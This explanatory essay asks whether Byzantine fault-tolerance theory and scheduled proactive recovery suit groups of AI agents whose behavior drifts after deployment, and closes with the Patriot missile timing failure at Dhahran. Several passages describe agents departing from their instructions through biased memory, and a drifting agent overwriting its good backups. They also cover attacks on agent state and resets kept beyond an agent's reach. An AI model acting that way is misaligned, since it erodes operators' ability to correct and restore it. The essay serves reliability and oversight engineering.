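# Do worst-case mobile adversary models fit gradual behavioral drift in deployed AI agents?

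## Fault bounds, moving adversaries and behavioral drift

Distributed computing studies systems in which several computers, or nodes, do one job together. Much of the theory concerns how many nodes can fail before the group's result becomes untrustworthy. The standard model for nodes that go bad and later recover is the mobile adversary, an imagined opponent that can corrupt different nodes over time, but no more than a fixed number in any one period. Protocols designed against this adversary have proofs that hold even if the corrupted nodes behave in the worst possible way.

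AI agents pose a seemingly similar problem, because their behavior can change after their operators have approved them, even with no attacker involved. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, and usually to a memory, so that it can carry out tasks over days or months. Operators also run agents in groups and have them vote or check each other's work. Whether the mathematics of bounded corruption applies to these groups depends on what the proofs assume.

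### Byzantine faults and the rule n ≥ 3f + 1

A Byzantine fault is a fault in which a node may behave in any way, including sending different answers to different peers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. The loyal ones must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the commander's. The paper proves that, with ordinary messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. For n nodes, of which up to f may be faulty, the requirement is n ≥ 3f + 1. The fault bound, f, is the largest number of faulty nodes for which the protocol's guarantee holds.

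The smallest case shows where the rule comes from. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which because the messages are the same in both cases. Lieutenant 1 has to obey a loyal commander, and so must attack whenever these messages arrive. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat when ordered to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore send the two loyal lieutenants in opposite directions. The same limit applies to larger groups. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating a third of the larger group, which is impossible.

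Suppose seven AI agents vote on whether to approve a payment. Seven is 3 × 2 + 1, so f is 2. Two faulty agents might never answer, so the protocol treats five matching votes as a decision instead of waiting for all seven. Any two sets of five agents drawn from the seven have at least three agents in common. If at most two agents are faulty, at least one of those three is correct and sends the same vote to everybody. One agent therefore cannot receive five approvals while another receives five rejections.

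This breaks down if a third agent becomes faulty. The four correct agents may split evenly, two for approval and two against. The three faulty agents send "approve" to one peer and "reject" to another. One peer then counts five approvals and the other five rejections, and both have what the protocol treats as a final decision. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) derives n > 3f from this kind of overlap between sets of voters, for a network where nobody can tell a slow node from a dead one. The argument does not depend on forged messages. That matters because Lamport and colleagues found that unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit, provided that nodes can also detect when a message is missing.

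*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often did better than the classical limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they maintained consensus in most network layouts with as many as six malicious nodes out of seven. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst that faulty nodes could do. The experiment tested particular malicious nodes, on problems where a correct agent can probably work out the answer alone and ignore its peers. Its success rates are useful, but they don't guarantee reliability against all opponents.

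### An adversary that moves

Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Optimal Self-Stabilizing Mobile Byzantine-Tolerant Regular Register with bounded timestamps* that a fault bound covering a system's whole life is poorly suited to long-running systems. If one agent in the group of seven goes bad each month and none recovers, the guarantee fails in the third month. Even if an agent is repaired, it still counts toward the fixed bound.

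*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) changed the fault bound from a limit on the whole run to a limit on each round. Its model, motivated by computer viruses, has n processors working in synchronized rounds and an adversary with t pebbles, where t is some constant fraction of n. At the start of every round, the adversary places its pebbles on any t processors. A pebble gives it complete control of a processor, including the ability to read and rewrite its memory and send any messages from it. When the adversary lifts the pebble, the processor reboots in the next round with a fresh copy of its program from read-only memory and a new supply of random numbers. Over a long run, the adversary may therefore visit every processor.

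Ostrovsky and Yung's method for keeping a secret shows why limiting faults per period can be enough. In outline, the processors hold a secret number s as shares of a random polynomial F of degree d, chosen so that F(0) = s. Each processor holds the value of F at its own point. Anyone with d + 1 shares can recover s, but d shares reveal nothing. An adversary moving through the network would eventually collect d + 1 shares, so the processors regularly draw a new random polynomial G with G(0) = 0, add its values to their shares and erase the old ones. The new polynomial still equals s at zero, but shares stolen before the refresh no longer combine with shares stolen after it, so the adversary has to start again. Ostrovsky and Yung choose d high enough that the adversary cannot visit the required number of processors during one refresh. An epoch is the period over which faults count against the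 fault bound, which in this scheme is roughly one refresh.

All of this depends on Ostrovsky and Yung's explicit assumption that detection of infected machines keeps pace with infection. If infection outran recovery, the whole network would eventually fall, which they call "a hopeless case". The assumption limits only the total number of infected machines, and the model doesn't require a detector that finds every one. The adversary decides where detection happens, so a processor whose pebble it never lifts stays corrupt and undetected forever.

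They also gave reasons for believing the bound. They wrote that viruses usually become noticeable once they have stayed and acted on a machine for long enough. A study of virus spread from the same period had found that the number of infected sites first grew exponentially and then settled at some fraction of the network. The bound for viruses therefore had some support from observed virus behavior and was not just a convenient choice of t.

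Later versions of the model differ on whether a released node knows that it was corrupted. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) lists requirements for agreement ranging from n > 3f to n > 6f, depending on the version. Under the stricter versions, seven agents tolerate one moving fault instead of two.

### Behavioral drift and its sources

Behavioral drift is unintended change in how a deployed agent acts, compared with how it acted when it was approved. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a progressive decline in behavior, decisions and coordination over long sequences of interactions. In Rath's example, an agent routes work to three specialist agents for database queries, compliance and cost analysis. Over hundreds of interactions, the routing agent gradually starts to favor some specialists, phrase its queries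 in common but unsuitable ways, and make more redundant handoffs. Each change is small, and a test of any single interaction would often miss it.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies drift separately from attacks that plant something harmful and trigger it later. Drift of this kind has no payload or trigger, and according to the survey it shows up only in monitoring across hundreds of sessions. A machine infected by a virus has a moment of infection, even if nobody noticed it at the time, but a drifting agent may have no such moment, which makes it harder to say in which epoch the fault belongs.

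One source of drift is accumulated memory and context. Agents store notes from earlier work, and reading them later affects what they do next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several ways this can cause problems. Repeated summarizing gradually removes detail from stored knowledge. An agent may save a clumsy workaround for a simple task as a skill and keep using it. Biases that build up in memory can also lead it to depart from its original instructions. None of these processes changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training.

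Continued training is another source of drift, and it does change the weights. An operator who retrains an agent on recent data to improve it at one task may alter its behavior elsewhere, so the version in use is no longer the one that was approved. Finally, the agent may stay the same while its users begin to ask for different things, the documents it consults change, or a provider replaces the underlying model. Such a replacement can affect many agents at once and is an example of a common cause, meaning a single event or shared component that makes several agents faulty together.

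Drift is milder than the faults in the theorems in one respect: a drifted agent will usually give everyone the same wrong answer, whereas a Byzantine node can give different wrong answers to different nodes. Bonomi and colleagues (2016) call a fault symmetric if all correct nodes perceive it in the same way. For a family of algorithms that bring nodes to approximately equal values, they report the requirement n > 3a + 2s + b, where n is the number of nodes, a the number of fully Byzantine faults, s the number of symmetric faults and b the number of faults obvious to all. Seven agents running such an algorithm could therefore tolerate three symmetric faults. Treating drift as Byzantine is cautious because the proof covers more misbehavior than drift normally produces, but it requires extra agents.

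### From a measured amount to a count

The mobile adversary model uses f to count faulty nodes, so it classifies each node as either faulty or not. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates agents into reliable, faulty and adversarial, but these are still categories, while research on drift mostly measures amounts. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* measures the distance between numerical representations of the agent's current memory and of a trusted reference record. *DriftGuard* (2026) scores a stored memory by comparing the agent's next action and the eventual outcome with and without that memory's influence. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) takes the decline in tool use with biased memories and subtracts the decline that comes from having any memories at all.

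Applying a fault bound to such measurements requires choosing a tolerance, the level of measured drift above which an agent counts as faulty. This choice can determine the result. Rath combines twelve measures, including output similarity over time and tool choice, into an index on which 1 means perfect stability. The paper uses three cut-offs. Drift is "detectable" below 0.85, an alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three successive measurement windows, and an agent enters the collection of drift cases after more than 100 interactions below 0.70. Suppose the seven voting agents score 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.83, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.68, and set aside the duration conditions.

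| Cut-off on Rath's index | Agents that count as faulty | Within f = 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 | No |
| 0.75 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 1 | Yes |

Nothing about the agents differs between the rows. (The seven scores are invented for illustration, and Rath's own results come from simulated workflows, so neither indicates how fast real agents drift.)

A generous tolerance would keep the count of faulty agents low, but the proofs depend on correct nodes following the protocol exactly. In the vote on the payment, one shared agent prevented two conflicting decisions by doing so, and the theorem does not count an agent with a score of 0.76 as partly correct. If the remaining drift can change how that agent votes on payments, then it is faulty for this purpose, whatever its index. A usable tolerance has to refer to the behavior on which the protocol relies, and a general index of stability may be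 a poor guide to that. Asking the group for only rough agreement does not help either. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and they found that the one-third limit still applies.

The tolerance also has a lower limit, because one tighter than the normal variation between runs would mark healthy agents as faulty. Voting on a result, as Lamport and colleagues note, assumes that all nonfaulty processors give the same output for the same input, and language models often vary from one run to the next. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation by running two models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b, twenty or thirty times under each condition without trying to control the results. The conditions included exact repeats of the same prompt.

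Drifting agents may sometimes be easier to classify as faulty or correct than the word "drift" suggests. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* varied the share of biased memories from none to all and found that a small share produced nearly the maximum effect. If agents generally respond this way, few will sit close to the tolerance, and the two categories will describe them fairly well. But there will be less warning, because behavior can change suddenly even when the memories behind it build up slowly.

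### What the theorems leave to the engineer

These proofs assume that no more than f faults occur per epoch, but they assume nothing about what causes the faults or how strongly they are correlated. A theorem about f Byzantine faults covers every possible behavior of any f nodes, so it covers f nodes that have drifted, whether slowly or suddenly, separately or together. If a bad update ruins two of the seven agents in the same minute, the other five still reach a sound decision.

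The origin of a fault affects whether a particular fault bound f is believable, but not whether the proof is valid. The objection that the mobile Byzantine model was made for attackers therefore has little force. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2023) describes the model's faults as "primarily due to external malicious causes rather than internal misbehavior", but it also lists software bugs among the faults that models of this type were introduced to capture.

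Correlation also matters indirectly. Castro and Liskov warn that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, because exceeding the bound becomes about as likely as a single fault. If each of the seven agents has a 5 percent chance of becoming faulty in an epoch, three or more fail together in about 0.4 percent of epochs when failures are independent, and in 5 percent when all seven always fail together. The theorem is true in both cases, but the system is more than ten times as likely to exceed the theorem's fault bound in the second.

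In *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006) call a system node-exhaustion-safe if it is guaranteed never to suffer more than f node failures, the maximum its designers assumed. Without repairs, every run must therefore end before failure f + 1. If the length of a run has no known limit and f + 1 failures will occur within a bounded time, no protocol can provide that guarantee. Sousa and colleagues add that a system may keep working correctly after more than f failures. Users may therefore not notice that the guarantee no longer holds.

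The dispute about drifting agents is therefore over whether anyone can justify a value of f. The size of the group does not justify one, because an operator who knows that seven agents can tolerate two faults still does not know how many will go wrong next month. For attackers, there is at least an argument from effort, since each separate machine may take them time and money to break into. Drift requires no such effort, so the argument does not apply to it. A bound on drift would have to come from measurements of how agents drift, as the bound on viruses came from measurements of how viruses spread, or from a design that keeps the agents apart and restores them often.

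The model describes a group of agents only if four assumptions hold, and a group can satisfy some of them but not others.

1. The number of agents that become faulty in an epoch has a bound, and there are grounds for the number chosen. Shared models, shared memories and shared tools all threaten this, because one change can reach every agent.

2. There is a clear line between faulty and correct. For drift this means a tolerance that someone can state in advance and measure, and that tracks the behavior the protocol needs.

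3. Recovery works. Ostrovsky and Yung could reload a clean program from read-only memory. The counterpart for an agent is a reset, which returns it to an approved state by clearing or restoring its context, memory, tools or weights. A partial reset may miss the problem: Bonomi and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, call a node "cured" when it runs the right program again but from an invalid state, and an agent with its approved weights and a distorted memory is in much the same position. If the cause lies in the agent's surroundings, even a complete reset only starts the process over.

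4. Recovery is fast enough. Operators need not wait for detection if they use proactive recovery, which restores every node on a schedule, whether or not it looks faulty. The schedule still has to beat the faults. Castro and Liskov express the requirement as a window of vulnerability, the stretch of time within which at most f nodes may become faulty if the guarantee is to hold. An operator who relied on detection instead, and needed hundreds of sessions to see the drift, would have to show that no more than f agents could cross the tolerance in the meantime.

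## Periodic recovery in Castro and Liskov's replicated file system

Ostrovsky and Yung's processors recover by reloading a clean program. A file server must also restore files that its users keep changing, and the only other current copies are on machines that may also be faulty. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000) presented the first system that recovers machines from Byzantine faults on a schedule.

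The system looks to its users like an ordinary network file server. It runs on n = 3f + 1 replicas, where f is the number of faulty replicas it can tolerate at a time. Each replica is a node that holds a complete copy of the files and of the program that serves them. The replicas start from the same state and carry out the same requests in the same order, and each request has only one possible result, so all correct replicas send the same reply. A user's machine accepts a reply once f + 1 replicas have sent it, since at least one of those must be correct. Castro and Liskov tested the system with four replicas, which can tolerate one fault at a time.

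### What happens when the timer goes off

Each replica has a watchdog timer, hardware that interrupts the machine at fixed intervals and hands control to a small program called the recovery monitor. The monitor is stored in read-only memory, so an attacker who has taken over the replica cannot change it without physical access. Earlier designs, including Ostrovsky and Yung's, needed the whole program in read-only memory. Once the monitor has control, recovery takes four steps.

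1. The monitor saves the replica's state to disk and reboots the machine with correct code. The code can come from a write-protected disk. Alternatively, the monitor compares the code with a stored digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and fetches a good copy from the other replicas if the two differ.

2. The replica changes its keys. Replicas use shared secret keys to prove who sent a message, and an attacker who once controlled a replica could otherwise go on impersonating its peers after the repair. A separate security chip signs the new keys and never reveals its own.

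3. The replica asks its peers how far they have got in the sequence of requests, and deletes any entries in its own log that lie beyond what a correct replica could have. It then announces that it is recovering, which makes the other replicas change their keys too.

4. The replica checks its files. It arranges them as a tree, with 4-kilobyte pages at the bottom and digests at every level, and compares its digests with those of its peers from the top down. It fetches only the pages that are corrupt or out of date. Before relying on a digest for the whole tree, it needs f + 1 replicas to vouch for it, so a faulty peer cannot pass off bad pages as good ones.

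The recovering replica keeps its state and continues to process requests during recovery. It is usually healthy, and if recovery wiped a healthy replica while f others were faulty, it would cause fault f + 1. Because nobody knows in advance whether the replica is faulty, the procedure has to repair a faulty replica without harming a healthy one.

### The length of the window

The guarantee holds if at most f replicas fail within any window of vulnerability. Castro and Liskov give the length of that window as

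Tv = 2Tk + Tr

where Tk is the longest time between key changes at a correct node, and Tr is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery.

The Tr term accounts for replicas that failed before a given period of length T and were still faulty when it began. These replicas failed no more than Tr before the start of the period. All the replicas that are faulty at some point during the period therefore failed within an interval of length T + Tr. If no more than f replicas fail in any interval that long, no more than f are faulty during the period.

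The right value for T depends on how long old messages stay usable. A correct replica acts when it has collected enough matching messages from its peers. If it could collect them over several days, more than f might come from replicas that were faulty at different times, even though no more than f were ever faulty at once. Replicas prevent this by discarding incomplete collections when they change keys and by rejecting messages that use old keys. T is 2Tk rather than Tk because, while the group is replacing its leader, a replica may accept a message without checking its key if f + 1 others vouch for it.

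Tr depends mainly on the schedule. No more than f replicas may recover at once, or the service could stop even without an attack, and 3f + 1 replicas in groups of f always need four turns. Castro and Liskov therefore set the watchdog period, the time between one replica's recoveries, to

Tw = 4 × s × Tn

where Tn is the time needed to recover a healthy replica under normal load, and s is a safety margin for busy periods. They expected s to be close to 1. The same arithmetic applies to the seven agents that vote on payments, which can go through recovery two at a time. If resetting an agent and checking the result took a day, no agent's turn could come round more often than every four days.

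Castro and Liskov measured the overhead with a benchmark that imitates a programmer copying, reading and compiling source code. They changed keys every 15 seconds.

| Size of file system and reboot time | Longest recovery | Watchdog period | Window | Slowdown from recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB, 1 second | 13.3 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 27% |
| 205 MB, 30 seconds | 42.6 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 16% |
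| 1 GB, 30 seconds | 143.7 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2% |

In each row, the window is the watchdog period plus 2Tk (30 seconds). This fits the formula because a replica that fails just after one recovery waits about one watchdog period for its next recovery to finish. The paper's introduction rounds the range to 2 to 10 minutes.

These figures come from a prototype in which Castro and Liskov simulated the security chip, the read-only memory and the watchdog in software, and simulated a reboot by making the replica sleep. The short windows also depend on no attacker having corrupted the files. In their 2002 article, they measured transfers between replicas at about 5 megabytes per second. At that rate, replacing a gigabyte would take more than three minutes for the transfer alone. An attacker who floods the network can lengthen Tr without limit. The replicas can time one another's recoveries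 and alert an administrator, but they cannot determine the true length of the window.

### Why recovery does not wait for detection

A replica under an attacker's control can behave correctly until the attacker decides to use it. If recovery waited for evidence of a fault, the attacker could take over replicas one at a time, keep each one behaving correctly, and use them together once there were more than f, the number of faulty replicas the system can tolerate. Castro and Liskov therefore recover every replica in turn, whether or not it shows signs of a fault.

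This is the strongest reason for thinking that their model suits drift. A drifting agent may be as hard to notice as an attacker that is hiding. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that classical failure detectors assume that a node either works or has crashed, and that an outside observer can tell which. An agent whose plan has gone wrong may still return an HTTP success code. A scheduled reset works equally well whether or not anyone can see the drift, and the operator doesn't have to measure each agent against a tolerance before resetting it. But the operator still needs a tolerance to choose the interval between resets, which depends on how quickly f + 1 agents could exceed that tolerance.

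*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) criticizes fixed schedules because a replica on a weekly schedule goes through recovery even if it is working correctly, while one that fails early in the week may wait days for its turn. The paper also notes that observers often have incomplete information about whether a replica has failed, which limits how much a more sophisticated schedule can improve on a fixed one.

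Sousa, Bessani and colleagues' *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery* (2007) keeps the schedule and also lets replicas report a peer as either certainly faulty or only suspected. If f + 1 replicas report a peer as certainly faulty, at least one of them is correct, so the accused replica recovers immediately. If f + 1 replicas report a peer but some only suspect it, the accused may be healthy, so it waits for a slot that the schedule keeps free for such cases. This prevents false alarms from taking too many working replicas out of service at the same time.

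They tested the design on a firewall with four replicas, one of which could be faulty. They allowed 150 seconds for each recovery, and the free slots doubled the recovery cycle from 10 minutes to 20. An attacker then had at most 22.5 minutes to take over a second replica. In one test, a compromised replica began flooding the local network after 50 seconds. With scheduled recovery alone, the firewall's throughput fell to about half until the replica's recovery began at 300 seconds. Throughput dipped for only one second when reports could also trigger a recovery.

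Flooding a network is a very conspicuous fault. Sousa and colleagues accept that no general method can detect every Byzantine fault, because what counts as bad behavior depends on the application, and they keep scheduled recoveries to remove dormant faults as well. For AI agents, peer reports could get an obviously broken agent out of use sooner. They would probably help less with drift, since agents that have drifted in the same direction may not recognize each other's behavior as abnormal.

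### When no schedule is fast enough

The formula for Tv gives the length of the window but leaves open whether f + 1 replicas can fail within it. If they cannot, the system has what Sousa and colleagues call exhaustion-safety. In their 2006 report they proved that scheduled recovery provides it if

TP + TD + Tπ < Tmin

where TP is the longest time between the starts of successive recoveries, TD is the longest time that a recovery takes, Tπ is the longest delay between nodes that should start together, and Tmin is the shortest time in which f + 1 nodes could fail. Suppose that an operator resets seven agents every week, that each reset takes an hour, and that every agent runs on its own timer, so that Tπ is zero. The operator then has to show that three agents cannot go bad within seven days and one hour.

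The proof needs two further conditions. A completed recovery must leave the node working, and the time needed for f + 1 new failures must not depend on how many nodes have already failed. The second condition is doubtful for agents that read one another's work, because one agent's bad notes may speed up another's drift.

Sousa and colleagues also showed that a fully asynchronous system, one with no time limits on processing or messages, cannot guarantee that recovery happens soon enough. For example, a compromised replica might slow down its own clock. Their solution is a separate recovery subsystem with guaranteed timing and protection from the rest of the machine. This protection matters less if all the faults are accidental. They say accidental faults occur at random, so a designer who studies the environment carefully can build a system that almost always stays within its bound. That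 reasoning doesn't hold for an attacker, who chooses when faults happen. Drift belongs with the accidental faults, which is encouraging, but the operator still has to find out how fast it happens. *Proactive Resilience Revisited* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) likewise makes the guarantee conditional on "appropriate assumptions about fault rate".

Accidental faults can also occur together. If a provider's update makes every agent faulty in the same minute, Tmin is practically zero and no recovery schedule can satisfy the inequality. Castro and Liskov warned about correlated failures, which include this case, and suggested making them less likely by giving the replicas different administrators, locations, configurations, operating systems and versions of the service program.

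They also claimed that, even without such diversity, recovery helps against bugs that appear only under particular timing, attacks that take longer than the window, and bugs due to aging. An example of aging is a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished with and eventually runs out. Staggered recovery can keep identical replicas from failing together even though they all have the same leak. Suppose the leak makes each of four replicas faulty nine minutes after its last recovery, and each recovers every ten minutes, at evenly spaced turns. Each replica is then faulty for the last minute of its cycle, but the turns are two and a half minutes apart, so no two replicas are ever faulty at once, as all four would be if they recovered at the same time.

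This is the most useful result in the paper for agents that drift because of what they accumulate. Seven copies of one agent with similar workloads may well go wrong after a similar number of sessions. Resetting them in turn means they reach that point at different times, which may keep the number of faulty agents within f even though they all share the same cause. It does not help when an outside cause affects all of them at once.

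### Resetting an agent instead of a replica

Most parts of Castro and Liskov's design have a counterpart for an AI agent. The difficulty lies in the last row of the table.

| File system | Agent | Source of the good copy |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer and recovery monitor | A scheduler that the agent cannot alter | The operator's own systems |
| Operating system and service program | Model weights, standing instructions and tool definitions | The approved version, stored by the operator or the provider |
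| Message keys | Passwords and access rights for tools | New ones from the operator |
| Files, checked against those of peers | Memory, notes and current context | No exact equivalent |

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) supports the requirement for storage out of the agent's reach. Its experiments compared backups the agent could access with backups in protected storage. Both repaired ordinary corruption, but only the protected ones survived an attack that also destroyed the backups the agent could access. The protected backups restored an identical, working copy after all eight attacks tested. Drift is unlikely to delete a backup, but a drifting agent that saves its own backups may gradually replace good copies with drifted ones.

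The security chip and fresh keys matter less here, and Castro and Liskov say that their assumptions can be looser when no malicious intelligence triggers the faults. But the keys also stopped replicas from using old messages, and an agent's messages can survive its reset in the notes and memories of its peers. With a staggered schedule, a freshly reset agent immediately resumes work with peers that have not yet been reset, and it may pick up the same bad habit from what they wrote. The 2Tk term in the window formula limits the age of the messages that can still influence a decision. If agents store one another's messages indefinitely, there is no such limit, and resetting each agent quickly does not make the window short.

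Checking the memory itself is harder still. A file server can detect a corrupt page because every correct replica holds the same bytes. Two agents that have served different customers hold different memories, and both may be correct. A mismatch between them doesn't indicate a fault, and copying a peer's memory would give one agent the other's history. Starting the agents as identical copies helps only briefly, because language models can answer the same prompt differently, and each answer becomes part of the agent's context.

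An operator can instead restore an agent from an earlier saved copy, but that copy will be out of date, whereas a replica of the file system gets the current files from its peers. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, every successful restoration in the main comparison also removed the one legitimate update that the experimenters had made. How much an agent would lose in practice depends on its work, since average changes per session ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 stored items across different patterns of use. The saved copy may also have been bad from the start. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a snapshot can be consistent as data and still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM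 Agents* (2026) separates internal state, which a system can rebuild, from external effects, which need some compensating action, such as recovering money the agent paid to the wrong supplier.

*BASE* (2003), by Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov, addresses a milder version of the problem of unlike replicas. The original system required every replica to run the same program deterministically, so one bug could make them all fail. BASE allows replicas to run different programs, including different operating systems and file systems. Its designers define an abstract state, which contains only what users of the service can observe, and write a wrapper for each program that translates between this state and the program's own data. The replicas compare and repair the abstract state and ignore differences in the programs' own data. Castro and colleagues also recommend restarting a recovering program from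 a clean internal state and rebuilding it from the abstract one, because its saved internal data may still be corrupt in ways that no repair function can fix.

A group of agents could similarly keep a structured record of open tasks, approvals, spending limits and facts about customers. A reset would empty an agent's context and memory and rebuild them from that record. This would remove bad habits held only in the agent's notes, along with any useful experience that the record had no place for. When a choice in BASE has no single right answer, such as a file's timestamp, one replica proposes a value and the others check that it is acceptable. Agents could handle payments in the same way, with one proposing a payment and the rest checking it against the record, so that they would not all have to produce the same text.

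Agents are likely to reach the method's limits quickly. When the underlying programs behave very differently, the wrappers need a lot of resources and are prone to bugs. Designers also have to know how each program behaves as seen by its users. Castro and colleagues were not much worried by this requirement, because "implementations whose behavior we cannot model are unlikely to be of much use". But people do use language models whose behavior they cannot model in that sense, and drift changes the behavior after designers have written the wrapper.

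Castro and Liskov could calculate their schedule because they had timed each stage of a recovery. Operators of agents mostly lack such figures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much state it loses and what resources it uses. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public evidence on 50 systems for running agents and found that only 19 of 128 reports from real use described a full recovery. People are probably more likely to write about recoveries that went wrong, so this isn't a success rate, but it gives little support for assuming that resetting an agent makes it correct.

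In their 2002 article, Castro and Liskov advise logging each recovery, with its duration and whether the replica turned out to be faulty. An operator could keep a similar record for agents by giving each one a fixed set of test tasks before and after its scheduled reset. The results from before the reset would show how many agents had crossed the tolerance in each epoch, which the operator needs to know to choose f, and those from after it would show whether the reset had worked.

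## Scheduled restarts against software aging: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

Scheduling resets requires knowing how quickly a system goes wrong, which a short calculation could show for one well-documented failure. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. An American Patriot air defense battery was protecting the air base there but never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the battery's computer stayed on.

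### How the error grew

A Patriot's radar first scans a wide area of sky. When it detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time since the radar last detected it to predict where a Scud would appear next. The system then searches only that region, called the range gate. If an object appears there, the system classifies it as a Scud and tracks it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, found that the value stored in the computer's 24-bit registers was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The calculated time therefore fell behind by about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, or 0.0034 seconds over the 36,000 ticks in an hour.

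A slow clock need not have caused a tracking error, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are 0.34 seconds too early, the difference between them is still right. Skeel found that the errors stopped canceling after programmers modified the 20-year-old software to deal with fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate way of converting clock time but used it in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The program could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full clock error in the result.

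| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures. The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 meters per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 meters per second) that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

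### The warning from Israel

On 11 February, the Army office responsible for Patriot software received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American units had produced no such data. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against external ones because they feared these might shut the system down.

Army officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. The officials nevertheless corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but did not specify a number of hours. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, in *Software Rejuvenation* (2004), add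 that the warning did not mention that switching the computer off and on would help. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### Working out the restart interval

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot will not track a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50 percent or more. That figure is the tolerance, and it refers directly to the task the system has to perform. Since the shift is proportional to running time, the Israeli data supply everything else:

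Drift rate = 20% ÷ 8 hours = 2.5% per hour

Time to reach the tolerance = 50% ÷ 2.5% per hour = 20 hours

GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work out how long a Patriot could safely run, although they had two weeks to do so.

A sensible schedule would restart the battery well before the 20-hour limit, because tracking works best with the target in the center of the gate. Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova, in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, say that a restart every eight hours could have prevented the failure. That would have kept the shift to 20 percent, or 40 percent if the crew had missed one restart. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so three a day would have put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. The schedule also meets the condition that Sousa and colleagues set for proactive recovery,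 since eight hours plus 90 seconds is much less than the 20 hours a freshly started unit takes to fail.

Restarts would have corrected the tracking, but they might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Restarting also carried a small risk. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, only one of the two batteries in range that evening was operational, so restarting it at the wrong moment would have left the area undefended for up to 90 seconds.

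The calculation also holds for only one version of the software. According to Skeel, the inaccurate value of 0.1 barely affected tracking until programmers corrected it in some places but not others. An operator who measured the drift before that change would have found almost none.

### Why more units would not have helped

The fault was gradual and silent, in that the system kept running normally while searching the wrong place. By the time of the attack, the battery had been past its limit for about 80 hours. The fault was also identical in every unit that ran the same software for the same length of time.

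Suppose seven such units start together and vote on where to look for a missile. After 19 hours, all seven still have the target inside the gate. After 21 hours, all seven vote for the same wrong place. The rule n ≥ 3f + 1 cannot help, because every unit becomes faulty at once, however large the group is. Restarting the units every eight hours prevents this fault, so the group doesn't need a vote to deal with it.

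The Boeing 787 had a similar fault. Its four main generator control units each contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that if all four units had started together, they would fail together, so having four would not keep the airplane from losing all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

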